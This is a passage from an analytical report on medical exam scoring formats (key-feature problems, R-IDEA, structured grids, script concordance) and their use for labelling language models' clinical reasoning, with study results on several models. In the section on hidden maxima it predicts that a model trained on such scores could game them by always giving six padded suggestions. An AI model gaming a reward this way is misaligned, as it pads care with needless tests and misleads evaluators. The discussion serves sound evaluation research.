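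The write-in format is the natural choice for labelling a model's reasoning, because the model has already written its own answer. But the annotator has to decide what counts as one answer. For example, a model that orders "routine bloods" has ordered several tests in one phrase. The Council avoids this problem on menus by allowing only one action per option, so an annotator would first have to split the model's text into single actions.

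### How answers earn credit

Each key feature is worth from 0 to 1. The Medical Council of Canada averages the key features within a case and then averages the cases, so a case with four key features counts no more than a case with one. Case writers choose how strict the scoring is within that scheme.

Some keys give partial credit. For a man brought in after repeated seizures, the candidate should ask about possible causes. Questions about alcohol, diabetes and medication earn 0.25 each, and a question about either cocaine or heroin earns the last 0.25. Other keys are all-or-nothing. For a man with a painful, swollen calf, the candidate may choose up to seven questions about his history. Choosing at least five of the six listed risk factors for a clot earns 1, and choosing four earns 0. Writers can give some answers more weight than others, but the Council prefers equal weights because unequal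 ones don't make the scores more reliable. Farmer and Page describe one exception, in which the examiners mark an answer as "must be present" and a candidate who leaves it out gets nothing for the question.

Candidates also score 0 on a question if they give too many answers, even if the correct answer is among them. Some questions state the limit, such as "list up to two". Others say "select as many as are appropriate", and the scoring key contains a maximum that the candidate can't see.

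This makes listing everything useless, and guessing rarely works when a question has several required answers. The question about the swollen calf has 26 substantive options. A candidate who ticked all 26 would score 0, and one who ticked seven at random would include five of the six risk factors about once in 570 attempts.

A harmful choice can also reduce the score to 0, whatever else the candidate chose. The Council calls these "killer" responses and uses them sparingly. Ordering an unnecessary angiogram (an X-ray study of the blood vessels) need not be one, because a hospital's radiologist or cardiologist would review the order and cancel it. There is no such review when someone prescribes a contraindicated drug or sends a patient home at night. By the same logic, a model that places orders directly should face more of these penalties than one whose suggestions a doctor reviews.

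Key-feature problems have no negative marking, so a candidate who stays within the limit loses no marks for a wrong answer that isn't harmful. Farmer and Page say that deducting marks doesn't make a test more reliable and may only separate students by their willingness to take risks.

The bleeding case shows how these rules combine. It has a write-in question for the diagnosis and a 16-option menu for the immediate steps, with a hidden maximum of six. The four candidates below are invented, but the marks follow the published key.

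| Diagnosis and choices | Diagnosis | No pelvic exam | Not sent home | Ultrasound | Case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placenta previa; ultrasound, blood count, intravenous line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Placenta previa; all 16 options | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Placenta previa; ultrasound, pelvic examination | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wrong diagnosis; blood count only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

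The third candidate might have killed the patient and still scores 0.75, because the penalty applies only to the key feature concerned. The fourth has achieved almost nothing and scores 0.5 for avoiding two actions. In a human examination, other cases will probably reveal both candidates' weaknesses. But if a developer used the case score to reward a policy model, good answers elsewhere could offset a dangerous one, and a model that recommended very little would get credit for everything it avoided.

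One remedy is to record harm separately from the average, as Jiang and colleagues propose in a rubric with a separate flag for safety-critical errors. A developer could also credit a model for avoiding a harmful action only when the model had proposed an adequate plan.

A policy model could learn to exploit a hidden maximum, because it would encounter the maximum thousands of times in training, while a student encounters it only a few times in one afternoon. The model might learn that six suggestions are usually within the limit and always make six. It would then no longer list everything, but it would still pad its answers with tests the patient doesn't need. This is a prediction from the scoring rule, and nobody appears to have tested it.

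### Marking the missing kidney check

For the invented patient who becomes breathless after hip surgery, the key features might read as follows. Given a stable adult who becomes breathless within days of major surgery and has a clear chest X-ray, the examinee will:

1. include pulmonary embolism in the differential diagnosis;
2. check kidney function before a scan that uses contrast dye;
3. order a CT angiogram or a ventilation-perfusion scan.

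These are invented, like the case, and clinicians would have to review them before anyone used them. The model's chain scores 1 on the first, 0 on the second and 1 on the third, or 0.67 overall. An annotator who had not thought of the kidneys would still find the omission by checking the chain against the list, but could miss it by marking only the written steps.

A developer who wants step labels must also decide which step gets that 0. At step 3 the model has not yet omitted the kidney check, because it could still do it at step 4. The omission becomes definite when the model orders the contrast scan. So each key feature could have a deadline, and the 0 for omitting it could go on the first step that passes that deadline.

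| Key feature | Deadline | In the model's chain | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider embolism | Before choosing a test | Done at step 1 | Met |
| Check kidney function | Before ordering a contrast scan | Absent when step 4 orders the scan | Omitted, placed on step 4 |
| Order a scan that can show a clot | Before the final diagnosis | Done at step 4 | Met |

Step 4 would need the label "kidney check omitted", not just "incorrect". Otherwise a verifier trained on it might learn that CT angiograms are wrong. If the model mentioned kidney function after ordering the CT angiogram, the label would stay, because the check would come too late. If the model ordered a ventilation-perfusion scan instead, the kidney check would not apply and should not count toward the average, since giving credit for it would reward the model for an unnecessary check that it didn't make.

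This scheme is a design proposal, and it has a gap. Key-feature questions test decisions and actions, not the reasons behind them. Step 3 of the chain overstates what the D-dimer shows, but that violates none of the three key features, and a model could order the right scan for a bad reason without losing a mark. The script concordance format does test that judgment about the D-dimer, so the two formats complement each other.

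A list of key features written for one patient is also of limited use for the next. The Medical Council of Canada warns that a problem rarely has one generic set of key features, since a diabetic in a coma and a tired adolescent with diabetes need different things. A verifier that scores new cases without a list has to identify what is missing, and the one that Zheng, Wang and colleagues trained often failed to. Giving the verifier each case's key features would make this easier, but someone would have to write them.

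### How well the examination measured

According to the Council, Cronbach's alpha averages about 0.70 for a 3.5-hour examination with 32 cases and about 71 key features. That is respectable for a test of decisions, though modest for an examination that can delay a career. The Council estimates that 45 to 50 cases would raise alpha to 0.80, although the usual formula for lengthening a test gives about 55 cases if the starting value is exactly 0.70. Farmer and Page cite a potential reliability of 0.8 in four hours, which seems optimistic compared with the Council's average. The Council calculates reliability from the 32 cases rather than the 71 key features because several decisions about one patient aren't independent evidence of skill.

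As evidence of validity, the Council cites its choice of content and what happens to candidates later. It claims that the format is the best predictor of future complaints against doctors, citing a 2007 study by Tamblyn and colleagues. Predicting complaints would be a more meaningful test than agreement with a panel, because complaints come from actual practice. However, the claim concerns a doctor's total score, which can predict complaints even if some key features are badly chosen, whereas step labels depend on the individual marks.

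The Medical Council of Canada no longer uses key-feature cases in its qualifying examination. It last used them in October 2024, and candidates that year answered 63 to 67 questions on 38 cases. The Council's *Changes to the MCCQE Part I in 2025* (2023) announced the removal of the cases, which aimed to give candidates a better experience, a shorter examination and faster results. The new version has 230 multiple-choice questions, and the appointment lasts 6.5 hours, down from nine, according to the Council's *Update from the MCC on upcoming activities* (2024). The Council first gave the new version in April 2025 (*April 9 to May 21, 2025, MCCQE Part I final results*).

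The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners made a similar change in July 2025. It kept the name "Key Feature Problem" for its exam but dropped the short written answers, as The Medical Republic's *Major college exam to be fully multi-choice* reported. The exam is still four hours long but now covers 70 scenarios, up from about 25, and the college expects faster marking. Under the old format, candidates lost marks for writing too much, and the average pass rate since 2021 was 71%, the lowest of the college's three exams.

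The reasons both bodies gave concern the candidates' exam day and the speed of marking. Neither said that key features had failed to measure clinical decisions, and both maintain that multiple-choice questions will still test those decisions. Covering 70 scenarios also goes further towards the more numerous, shorter cases that Bordage and Page originally argued for. But a multiple-choice question has to list the right action among its options, so it is a poor way to find out whether someone would have remembered it. A developer labelling a model's written reasoning has a stronger reason than an examining body to keep written answers, because much of the purpose of labelling is to find omissions.

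### Omissions by language models

A search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, found no study that gave language models key-feature problems and scored their answers by the format's rules. Such studies may exist elsewhere, but nothing comparable to the work on script concordance tests has turned up.

The nearest substitute is a benchmark on cancer care that labels omissions separately from errors. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NPC-RubricBench, which uses the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat behind the nose. The benchmark divides each patient's care into as many as six stages, from the first investigations to follow-up after treatment, and at each stage a model is given only what was known at the time. The team tested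 30 models against 17,688 criteria, each written for a particular patient and stage.

A model can meet a criterion about a decision, meet it partly where the criterion allows, get the decision wrong or leave it out. The balance between errors and omissions varied with the stage of care. In staging, where the model works out how far the cancer has spread, errors in decisions were most common, at 48.2%. Omissions were more frequent in the work-up (33.4%) and at follow-up (30.4%). This makes sense because staging requires definite categories, which a model will nearly always supply, rightly or wrongly, whereas a work-up or follow-up plan is a list of things to remember.

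These rates cover models of very different ability. Overall scores for decision quality ranged from 29.8 out of 100 for HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a small medical model, to 85.6 for GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. GPT-5.1 scored 96.7 in the work-up, so it can't have left out much there. It scored 82.0 at follow-up and 54.2 in staging.

In the work-up, GPT-5.1 and HealthGPT-Pro-4B scored almost the same for identifying and using the available evidence (94.3 and 93.1). For decision quality, which at this stage means choosing the right further investigations, GPT-5.1 scored 96.7 and HealthGPT-Pro-4B scored 37.3. Labels that checked only how a model handled the available evidence would have rated the two about the same.

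Zhang and colleagues also varied how specific the request was. Compared with a focused request, a broad one lowered the decision quality of all 30 models, and a detailed checklist raised it. They infer that models may contain a good deal of medical knowledge and still have difficulty identifying the priorities unaided. More specific requests seem to help models in the way that a menu's hints help human candidates. This suggests that a model's score on key features would depend heavily on whether the question named them, and that the broad request is the better test of what a model will recall without hints. With the checklist, however, answers included more claims that the record did not support and followed safety constraints less well.

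NPC-RubricBench differs from a key-feature test in that each patient at each stage has nearly 19 criteria on average, where the Council would have two or three. In a simple average over 19 criteria, an answer with one fatal omission loses about 5% of the total score, compared with a third in a case with three key features. However, the team generated its criteria from reusable templates for each stage and filled in the details from each patient's record. That may be a practical way to write lists for many patients if they have the same disease and follow a similar course of treatment.

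### Who decides what is critical

The format depends on experts agreeing about which steps are critical, and there is some evidence that they do. In a 1995 study that the Medical Council of Canada cites, clerkship directors, the doctors who run students' hospital placements, endorsed 92% of the key features the Council's committee had written. Endorsing a list is easy, but the directors also came up with 94% of the committee's key features themselves when told only the problem, the patient's age and the clinical situation.

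Even that figure makes the format look somewhat better than it is. If each director wrote several key features, their combined lists would cover most of the committee's even if any two directors' lists differed a good deal. The figure also excludes key features that directors thought critical but the committee left out. Those omissions matter for labelling because a model isn't penalised for missing a step that isn't in the key.

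Writers can avoid some disputes by narrowing the conditions under which a key feature applies. The key features above begin with "a stable adult" because doctors might reasonably refuse to wait for a kidney result when a patient is deteriorating fast. Narrower conditions make it easier to agree, but the key feature then covers fewer patients.

Sound but unusual approaches are harder to accommodate. A key can list several acceptable answers, but only ones that somebody thought of beforehand. The third key feature for the breathless patient accepts either of two scans. Suppose a model orders an ultrasound of the legs first. If it shows a clot in a large vein, doctors can often start treatment without scanning the chest, since the treatment is much the same. This is a reasonable way to proceed without contrast dye, but the key gives the model 0 for the scan.

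Writing the key feature as a goal, such as "confirm or exclude a clot", would give credit for the leg ultrasound. The Council tells its writers to use specific actions rather than goals. This is right for an examination, because two markers will agree more often about whether a candidate ordered a CT angiogram than about whether a plan would confirm a clot. Jiang and colleagues instead credit any defensible equivalent, which leaves the rater to decide what is defensible. A list of actions keeps raters consistent, but it can make all of them wrongly deny credit to a good alternative that a goal would allow.

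A workable compromise would be to mark against specific actions but have a clinician review any unlisted action before it is scored 0. If the clinician accepted the action, it would be added to the key for later answers. Examiners already do something similar when they first try out a menu question in write-in form and use the candidates' wrong answers as options. The review would have to come before training, because a policy model rewarded against the original key would learn to stop ordering the leg ultrasound, even when the ultrasound was well justified.

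## Rubrics for differential diagnosis and written reasoning

Rubrics for written reasoning assess the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself, whereas key-feature problems assess only the decision. Teachers use several of these rubrics to mark admission notes, in which a trainee summarises a new patient's case, lists the possible diagnoses and argues for one. A language model's answer to a written case has a similar form, so researchers have applied these rubrics to models with little change.

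### How IDEA and R-IDEA give points

IDEA takes its name from four parts of a good note: an interpretive summary of the patient's problem, a differential diagnosis that commits to a most likely condition, an explanation of that choice, and alternative diagnoses with reasons. A rater marks each part on a three-point scale. Schaye, Miller and colleagues (2021) report in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* that IDEA has no description of what a note must contain to earn each mark. When they tried it on 15 notes, the intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability across raters, was 0.55. With so few notes, the true value could have been anywhere from about zero to 0.84.

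The team then rated 90 real notes over three rounds, discussed every disagreement and wrote descriptions to settle them. This produced Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA), which has a maximum score of ten points.

| Domain | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, the time course, and precise medical terms such as "monoarticular" (in one joint) |
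| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | 1 if the list or its order is only implied, or if it names a mere category such as "cardiac"; 2 for an explicit list with explicit priorities |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 0–2 | 1 for one objective finding, 2 for two or more |
| Explanation of alternatives | 0–2 | The same, for at least one alternative |

Three of the developers rated the same 50 notes, and the intraclass correlation rose to 0.84. That is high, but all three had helped write the descriptions, so outside raters might agree less. Other teachers could use the tool after a 15-minute introduction, though Schaye and colleagues don't report how well those teachers agreed.

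The 30 trainees in the study wrote 252 notes, which had an average score of 5.75. Trainees earned most of the points for the summary (3.37 of 4) and few for explaining alternatives (0.49 of 2). The developers set 6 as the threshold for high-quality reasoning, and 53% of the notes reached it.

A note can score 6 without giving any reasons, by earning four points for the summary and two for a ranked list. The points for explanation depend on whether a finding is present, not on whether it supports the diagnosis. The raters saw only part of each patient's record, so they judged whether the note demonstrated reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. Schaye and colleagues expected a supervising doctor to judge both.

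In the invented hip-surgery case, the model's five steps contain no summary, so they earn 0 for that item. They list three diagnoses and settle on embolism, which earns 2, although a strict rater might give 1 because the order of the other two is unclear. The D-dimer earns 1 as evidence about the leading diagnosis, and the clear chest X-ray earns 1 as evidence about an alternative, pneumonia, bringing the total to 4.

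If the model had opened with "a 62-year-old with acute breathlessness five days after hip surgery", its total would have doubled to 8, because that phrase contains all four features of a summary, even though the model would only have repeated the notes. The overstated D-dimer earns its point with or without this opening. Neglecting heart failure loses no points, because one explained alternative is enough, and R-IDEA has no item for the missing kidney check.

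### The Assessment of Reasoning Tool

The Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine's *Assessment of Reasoning Tool* (ART) helps teachers give feedback to a trainee who presents a patient aloud. It has a wider scope than R-IDEA. According to Jiang and colleagues, the teacher considers how the trainee gathered information to test hypotheses, represented the problem, prioritised the differential, chose worthwhile tests and reflected on their own thinking. A teacher using ART might therefore ask the model in the invented case what it had checked before ordering the scan.

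Researchers later rebuilt ART as a numerical scale with 15 items, each rated from 1 to 5. To validate it, they made 18 videos in which learners of varying skill presented patients, and 152 teachers each rated two of them. Jiang and colleagues describe the agreement on reasoning scores as only fair to good, even with trained examiners. Agreement is probably lower than with R-IDEA because raters have to judge quality instead of mostly counting.

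### Links between findings and diagnoses

A structured reflection grid gives each possible diagnosis its own row, in which the examinee enters the findings for and against it. The marker credits the diagnosis together with those findings. The model's chain in the invented case fills very little of the grid:

| Diagnosis | Findings for | Findings against |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | Raised D-dimer (step 3) | None |
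| Pneumonia | None | Clear chest X-ray (step 2) |
| Heart failure | None | None |

The last row is empty because the model gave no findings for or against heart failure. A fuller answer would list the recent surgery as a finding for embolism and the clear X-ray as a finding against heart failure, since heart failure severe enough to cause breathlessness often shows on an X-ray.

Each entry links one finding to one diagnosis and gives the link a direction. Steps in a chain of clinical reasoning are often claims of this kind, so the link is closer to a step label than anything in R-IDEA or ART, whose marks apply to the whole note or presentation. Steps 2 and 3 of the chain are links. Step 1 creates the rows, and step 5 is the choice among them. Step 4 is a plan, which the grid doesn't cover, so a developer would still need key features or something like them for the kidney check.

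A script concordance item also pairs a finding with a diagnosis, but it supplies both, whereas a grid requires the examinee to think of them and so reveals omissions. The grid does not record how strongly a finding supports or opposes a diagnosis. The D-dimer goes in the same cell whether the model calls embolism "slightly" or "much" more likely, so a marker would have to add a scale, such as -2 to +2, to record what was wrong with step 3.

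Finding the links in ordinary prose can be difficult. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* describes an attempt to automate R-IDEA scoring. The researchers had to merge the points for the leading diagnosis with those for the alternatives because the AI models available could not reliably tell the two apart. In terms of the grid, the models could not reliably match a finding to its row. Newer models may do this better. Human raters on the project marked the stretches of text that named a diagnosis, stated a finding or connected the two, which is close to annotating links one at a time.

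There is little evidence on how well markers of such grids agree. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave a model six diagnostic cases from an earlier trial, whose marking scheme also credits findings for and against each diagnosis. Two physicians agreed only moderately on the total scores (kappa 0.42), but the model gave one answer per case, so this figure is based on only six answers.

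### Near-perfect scores for a model

The same study, which appeared in Science in April 2026, used R-IDEA in another experiment. The model was o1-preview, from 2024, and the 20 cases came from NEJM Healer, a set of virtual patients designed for assessing clinical reasoning. These are the numbers of answers that earned all ten points:

| | Perfect scores | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 | 97.5% |
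| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 | 59% |
| Attending physicians | 28 of 80 | 35% |
| Residents | 16 of 72 | 22% |

OpenAI had replaced o1-preview well before the paper came out. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this and expect newer models to do as well or better.

Two physicians gave the same score to 79 of the 80 answers, with a kappa of 0.89. Because 78 answers earned full marks, the physicians had little opportunity to disagree, and the kappa depends almost entirely on how they scored the two or three answers that fell short.

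The model's large lead over the physicians may partly reflect how much people are willing to write. Schaye and colleagues suggest that their trainees scored poorly on alternatives because they spent less time explaining them, rather than because they lacked a separate skill. A busy doctor may save time by leaving out a second finding that seems obvious, but a model has no such time pressure.

The model did less well on another measure from the same cases. Brodeur and colleagues measured what share of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions a doctor must consider, appeared in the answers to the first stage of 18 cases. The median for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly higher than for GPT-4, attending physicians or residents. A median below 100% means that at least half of the model's 18 answers missed at least one of these diagnoses. If the 18 answers were among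 the 80 that the raters marked with R-IDEA, as seems likely, at least seven of the incomplete ones earned full marks.

Newer models have also received generous R-IDEA scores. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. The models had to request clinical information one item at a time, over three rounds. The reasoning of 17 of the models scored an average of 8.22 on an adapted version of R-IDEA, and 91.1% of the scores were 6 or higher.

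On R-IDEA's differential domain, which concerns whether the list of diagnoses is explicit and ranked, these models earned 89% of the available points. A separate score in the same study, for how well a model weighed the competing diagnoses, averaged 43.6% across all 32 models and was every model's weakest area. The gap probably arises because a model can present a differential well and still get it wrong. The choice of models can't explain it, because the standard deviation between models on the separate score was under ten points.

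Models with higher R-IDEA scores tended to be more accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.56, so the abstract overstates the case when it says the scores "decorrelated from accuracy". Because that correlation compares different models, it doesn't show whether R-IDEA can distinguish sound from unsound chains by the same model, which a developer would need a label to do.

Braitsch and colleagues also looked for specific reasoning errors and found them in only 8.8% of the evaluations, although the models' diagnoses were fully correct less than half the time. One reason may be that the models requested too little information. In the last round they obtained only about a quarter of what was available, and a model can reason sensibly about the results it has without having requested other important ones.

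### Strong final diagnoses and weak differentials

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, published in the same month. They gave 21 models 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They presented each case in stages, with questions about the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis, management and other points of reasoning. Medical students scored the answers against the manual's key, giving full credit only if an answer included every correct option and no incorrect one. Only one student scored each answer, so the study has no figure for agreement between raters.

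Models did best on the final diagnosis. On the differential diagnosis, their failure rates, meaning the share of questions not answered fully correctly, often exceeded 80%. The press release from Mass General Brigham makes the stronger claim that every model failed more than 80% of the time.

Under all-or-nothing marking, a model can fail 80% of the time and still have a fair idea of what might be wrong with the patient. Suppose a question has ten options and the model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten right about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fail the other 80%.

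Other figures in the paper suggest that the accuracy measure gave partial credit. Overall accuracy was between 81 and 90% for every model, and a statistical model estimated that accuracy on differential questions was only about 21 percentage points lower than on final diagnoses. These figures are inconsistent with an accuracy below 20% on differentials.

#### The PrIME-LLM score

Rao and colleagues combine the five kinds of question in a single score called PrIME-LLM. They plot a model's accuracy on each kind along one of five evenly spaced spokes and join the points. The score is the area of the resulting shape, divided by the area for a model with 100% on every spoke. Each pair of neighbouring spokes encloses a triangle whose area is proportional to the product of the two accuracies, so for accuracies *a*₁ to *a*₅ the score is

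PrIME-LLM = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5.

If all five accuracies are equal, the PrIME-LLM score is their square. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest score, 64%, while Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest, 78%. A model would get those scores with equal accuracies of 80% and 88%. Rao and colleagues argue that PrIME-LLM reveals differences that plain accuracy hides. But squaring alone would spread the scores out, and the two measures rank the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.98).

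The area is also supposed to reward balance. It doesn't always do so, because it depends on which spokes are next to each other:

| Five accuracies, in order around the plot | Average | PrIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 50%, 50%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 80% | 65% |
| 50%, 100%, 50%, 100%, 100% | 80% | 60% |

A model with two weak areas next to each other in the paper's list of five can get a slightly higher combined score than a perfectly balanced model. Differential diagnosis and testing, where the models were weakest, are adjacent in that list. The separate accuracies are therefore more informative than the combined score, especially for finding which kind of step went wrong.

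### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The marking rules probably account for much of the contrast. An answer could list five plausible diagnoses in order and support them with findings, but omit one that the key requires. That answer could earn ten points on R-IDEA but would fail under Rao and colleagues' rule. The results for cannot-miss diagnoses show that o1-preview's answers often had such omissions.

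Both studies found that the amount of information matters. Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1, the later full version of the model, the records of 76 real emergency patients at three stages of care. The model's list of up to five diagnoses contained the right one, or one very close to it, for 67.1% of patients at triage, when little was known, and 81.6% at admission to the hospital. The figures for two attending physicians were 55.3% and 50.0% at triage, and 78.9% and 69.7% at admission.

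The model was thus furthest ahead of the doctors at the stage where its own performance was worst. Its early differentials would look strong in a comparison with doctors but weak when marked against an answer key. Rao and colleagues tested no doctors and say that their study was not designed for such a comparison. Doctors might well fail most of the same questions under all-or-nothing marking.

The models also differed between the studies. Brodeur and colleagues concentrated on models built to reason at length, whereas Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings switched off. Even with those settings off, the models that developers had optimised for reasoning averaged 76% on PrIME-LLM, compared with 67% for the rest. Extended reasoning might have raised the scores further, but neither study shows by how much.

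### Long lists and full marks

Some rubrics favor answers that mention everything. A critic writing as allenlimd makes this objection in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* to another part of the Science paper, on patient management decisions. In that part, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. One question offered 19 points across 22 items and deducted nothing for unnecessary tests. An abdominal CT scan earned the same point as screening for food insecurity.

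The critic also describes a patient who turned out to have Crohn disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the raters still graded the plan "helpful", one step below the top grade. Key-feature problems avoid rewarding such long lists by giving 0 to a candidate who selects too many options.

The objection has less force against the emergency experiment. Everyone could list at most five diagnoses, the raters didn't know which lists came from a model, and o1 still had a significant advantage at the first two stages. The objection doesn't apply directly to R-IDEA, because a third or fourth finding adds no points. R-IDEA's weakness is that a fluent writer can easily get full marks on every part. With the opening phrase described earlier and two more findings, perhaps the recent surgery in support of embolism and the absence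 of fever against pneumonia, the invented chain would score ten out of ten even though it would still overstate the D-dimer and leave the kidneys unchecked.

Once nearly every answer earns full marks, the scores no longer help to tell answers apart. In a random pair drawn from GPT-4's 80 answers, the chance that exactly one is perfect is about 49%, compared with about 5% for o1-preview. A verifier could match 97.5% of the labels on o1-preview's answers by calling them all perfect without reading them, and a developer who used the scores as training rewards would seldom see one attempt score higher than another.

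Reliability also suffers when answers differ very little in quality, because raters' errors then make up much of the variation in scores. Brodeur and colleagues had this problem when two physicians graded the model's choice of the next test. The physicians agreed on 87% of the plans, but kappa was only 0.26. Most plans fell into the top category, so chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement.

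Reasoning that scores at this ceiling may still have faults that the rubric can't record. A harder rubric has to check something R-IDEA ignores, such as whether a finding actually supports the diagnosis.

### A rubric written for language models

Jiang and colleagues published their rubric in September 2026 and revised it in October. It is based partly on all three families of instrument: script concordance tests for its treatment of new evidence, key-feature problems for critical steps, and ART and R-IDEA for problem summaries and differentials. Raters give marks from 1 to 5 in seven domains: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, reasoning about time, uncertainty, safety and communication.

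Validity is the part of the reasoning process closest to a step label. It requires each inference to be clinically defensible, but the inference doesn't have to be certain. An answer scores 3 if it has one or two questionable inferences that don't materially change the main conclusion. To score 5, an answer must explicitly connect evidence to inference and claim no more than the evidence allows.

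The rubric can record each fault in the invented chain separately. The D-dimer step would probably limit the validity score to 3, since embolism is a reasonable conclusion anyway. On a separate scale for belief updating, recognising relevant evidence but substantially overreacting to it scores 2. Omitting the kidney check would lower the completeness score, to 2 if the omission materially weakened the plan.

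These marks still apply to the whole answer. Validity is defined for single steps, but the rater reports one number for all of them. A developer who wanted step labels would have to apply the definition to each step in turn, which Jiang and colleagues don't describe. Their rule for recording errors would help, since the rater records each underlying error once, with an identifier, and links any other marks it affects to that identifier. If a misread scan led to a wrong diagnosis and then a wrong treatment, the rater would record one error with two consequences instead of three independent errors.

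Before seeing any answers, the writers of a case list dangerous actions and omissions, along with acceptable alternatives. An answer with any of the listed errors gets the safety flag, whatever its scores. In the weighting that Jiang and colleagues suggest for diagnostic tasks, safety counts for only 10%, so an answer with 1 for safety and 5 for everything else would average 4.6. The flag makes the danger visible despite the high average. An answer without the flag may still be unsafe, because the list may not cover every dangerous error.

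The whole proposal is still untested, and Jiang and colleagues call the descriptions of each mark provisional. They expect raters to need training, and cite the modest agreement between raters using ART as a reason. Phrases such as "clinically defensible" and "materially weakens" leave at least as much to the rater's judgment as ART does.

### Written reasons and how the model reached its answer

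Jiang and colleagues also repeatedly stress that a model's written rationale need not show how it arrived at its answer. Better agreement between raters would not remove this limit. They cite work by Zeng and colleagues, who found that models often wrongly predicted how a change to a prompt would affect their own output. A high mark for reasoning is therefore a judgment about the text the model produced for one case and one prompt.

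A medical student's note has a similar limitation, since a student can recognise a disease at once and work out the justification afterwards. But a teacher can question the student, while someone assessing a model may not even have the full text of its reasoning. Braitsch and colleagues had to leave the GPT-5 and Gemini models out of their R-IDEA analysis because those models provided only summaries of their reasoning.

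Jiang and colleagues recommend testing whether a written reason played any part in the answer by changing the evidence and seeing whether the conclusion changes. In the invented case, an experimenter could replace the raised D-dimer with a normal one and ask again how likely embolism is. A normal result is fairly strong evidence against a clot, so the probability should fall. If it hardly changes, the D-dimer probably had little effect on the diagnosis, regardless of what was written in step 3.

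Merely deleting the D-dimer could give a misleading result, because the recent surgery and the clear X-ray might keep embolism at the top of the list even if the model had used the D-dimer exactly as its written reasoning described. The test also takes several runs for each finding, because a model's answers vary between runs. A label for step 3 can be correct without this test, since the sentence overstates the evidence however the model reached its diagnosis. But the label can't establish that a model trained to write a more careful sentence would weigh the D-dimer more carefully.

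## How many experts, cases and steps a trustworthy key needs

A clinician who labels step 3 of the invented chain as overstated is giving one opinion, and a colleague might disagree. Asking more clinicians makes the label more stable, but each extra opinion takes time that could have gone to another step or another patient. Medical educators have studied this trade-off, mostly for examinations that rank people.

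### Panel size

The usual advice on panel size for script concordance tests comes from work by Gagnon and colleagues, which Fournier and colleagues summarise. A high-stakes examination needs about 15 panellists for acceptable reliability. Panels of more than 20 bring only a marginal gain, and with fewer than 10 the reliability estimates contain more error. A smaller panel is enough for a practice test.

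Sampling error explains most of this pattern. Suppose 40% of all suitable clinicians would choose +1. In a random panel of *n* members, the share choosing +1 has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / *n*). That is 22 percentage points for a panel of five, 15 for ten, 13 for 15, 11 for 20 and 9 for 30. Going from five members to ten reduces the standard error by more than three times as much as going from 20 to 30.

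The advice applies to total scores, in which errors in the key partly cancel out over 60 or so questions. An error in the label on a single step is not offset in this way. Suppose 50% of clinicians would choose 0, 40% would choose +1 and 10% would choose +2. In about 30% of random panels of 15, +1 would get more votes than 0, and the two would tie in roughly another 10%. This affects aggregate scoring fairly little, because both answers usually earn a good deal of credit whichever gets more votes. If a key kept only the most popular answer, a new panel would often reverse it.

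Full panels also take a lot of expert time. If 15 clinicians each spend an hour on 60 questions, every question takes 15 minutes of expert time. At that rate, the 800,000 step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected for mathematics would take 200,000 hours, about a century of full-time work for one person. A developer could use full panels for a small set of steps used in checking, but would have to use far fewer raters per step for training data. That may be acceptable because a verifier learns from many labels and their random errors partly cancel, as they do in a total score, although errors that most clinicians share would not.

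A test that covers several specialties needs several panels. *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students’ clinical reasoning* describes an examination with seven panels, from general practice to surgery, each with 10 to 16 members, which makes at least 70 places to fill. Fournier and colleagues say that recruiting is not difficult in practice, because the questions resemble a clinician's daily work and need no preparation.

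### Who should be on the panel

Fournier and colleagues say panellists should represent the profession that the examinees hope to join. They prefer doctors with good overall experience of a field to experts in a narrow part of it. For a test of family doctors' knowledge of gynaecology, they say the choice between family doctors and gynaecologists depends on the test makers' goals. A language model isn't joining a specialty, so a developer would have to choose panellists based on where the model will be used. A surgical ward doctor and a lung specialist see different mixes of patients, so they might reasonably start from different probabilities that the breathless patient has an embolism.

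Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of panelists’ experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, measured how much the panel's experience changes the scores. They took the answers of 935 French students to 30 questions on cardiology and emergency medicine, and scored them against different panels. Their 75 panellists were 31 residents, 21 less experienced physicians and 23 more experienced ones, with the dividing line at the median of five years after residency. (Another 33 experts had returned incomplete forms, so recruiting may be harder than Fournier and colleagues suggest.) These were the students' median scores:

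| Panel drawn from | 10 members | 15 members | 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 68.4 | 70.1 | 69.1 |
| Less experienced physicians | 67.7 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| More experienced physicians | 62.5 | 66.0 | 65.4 |

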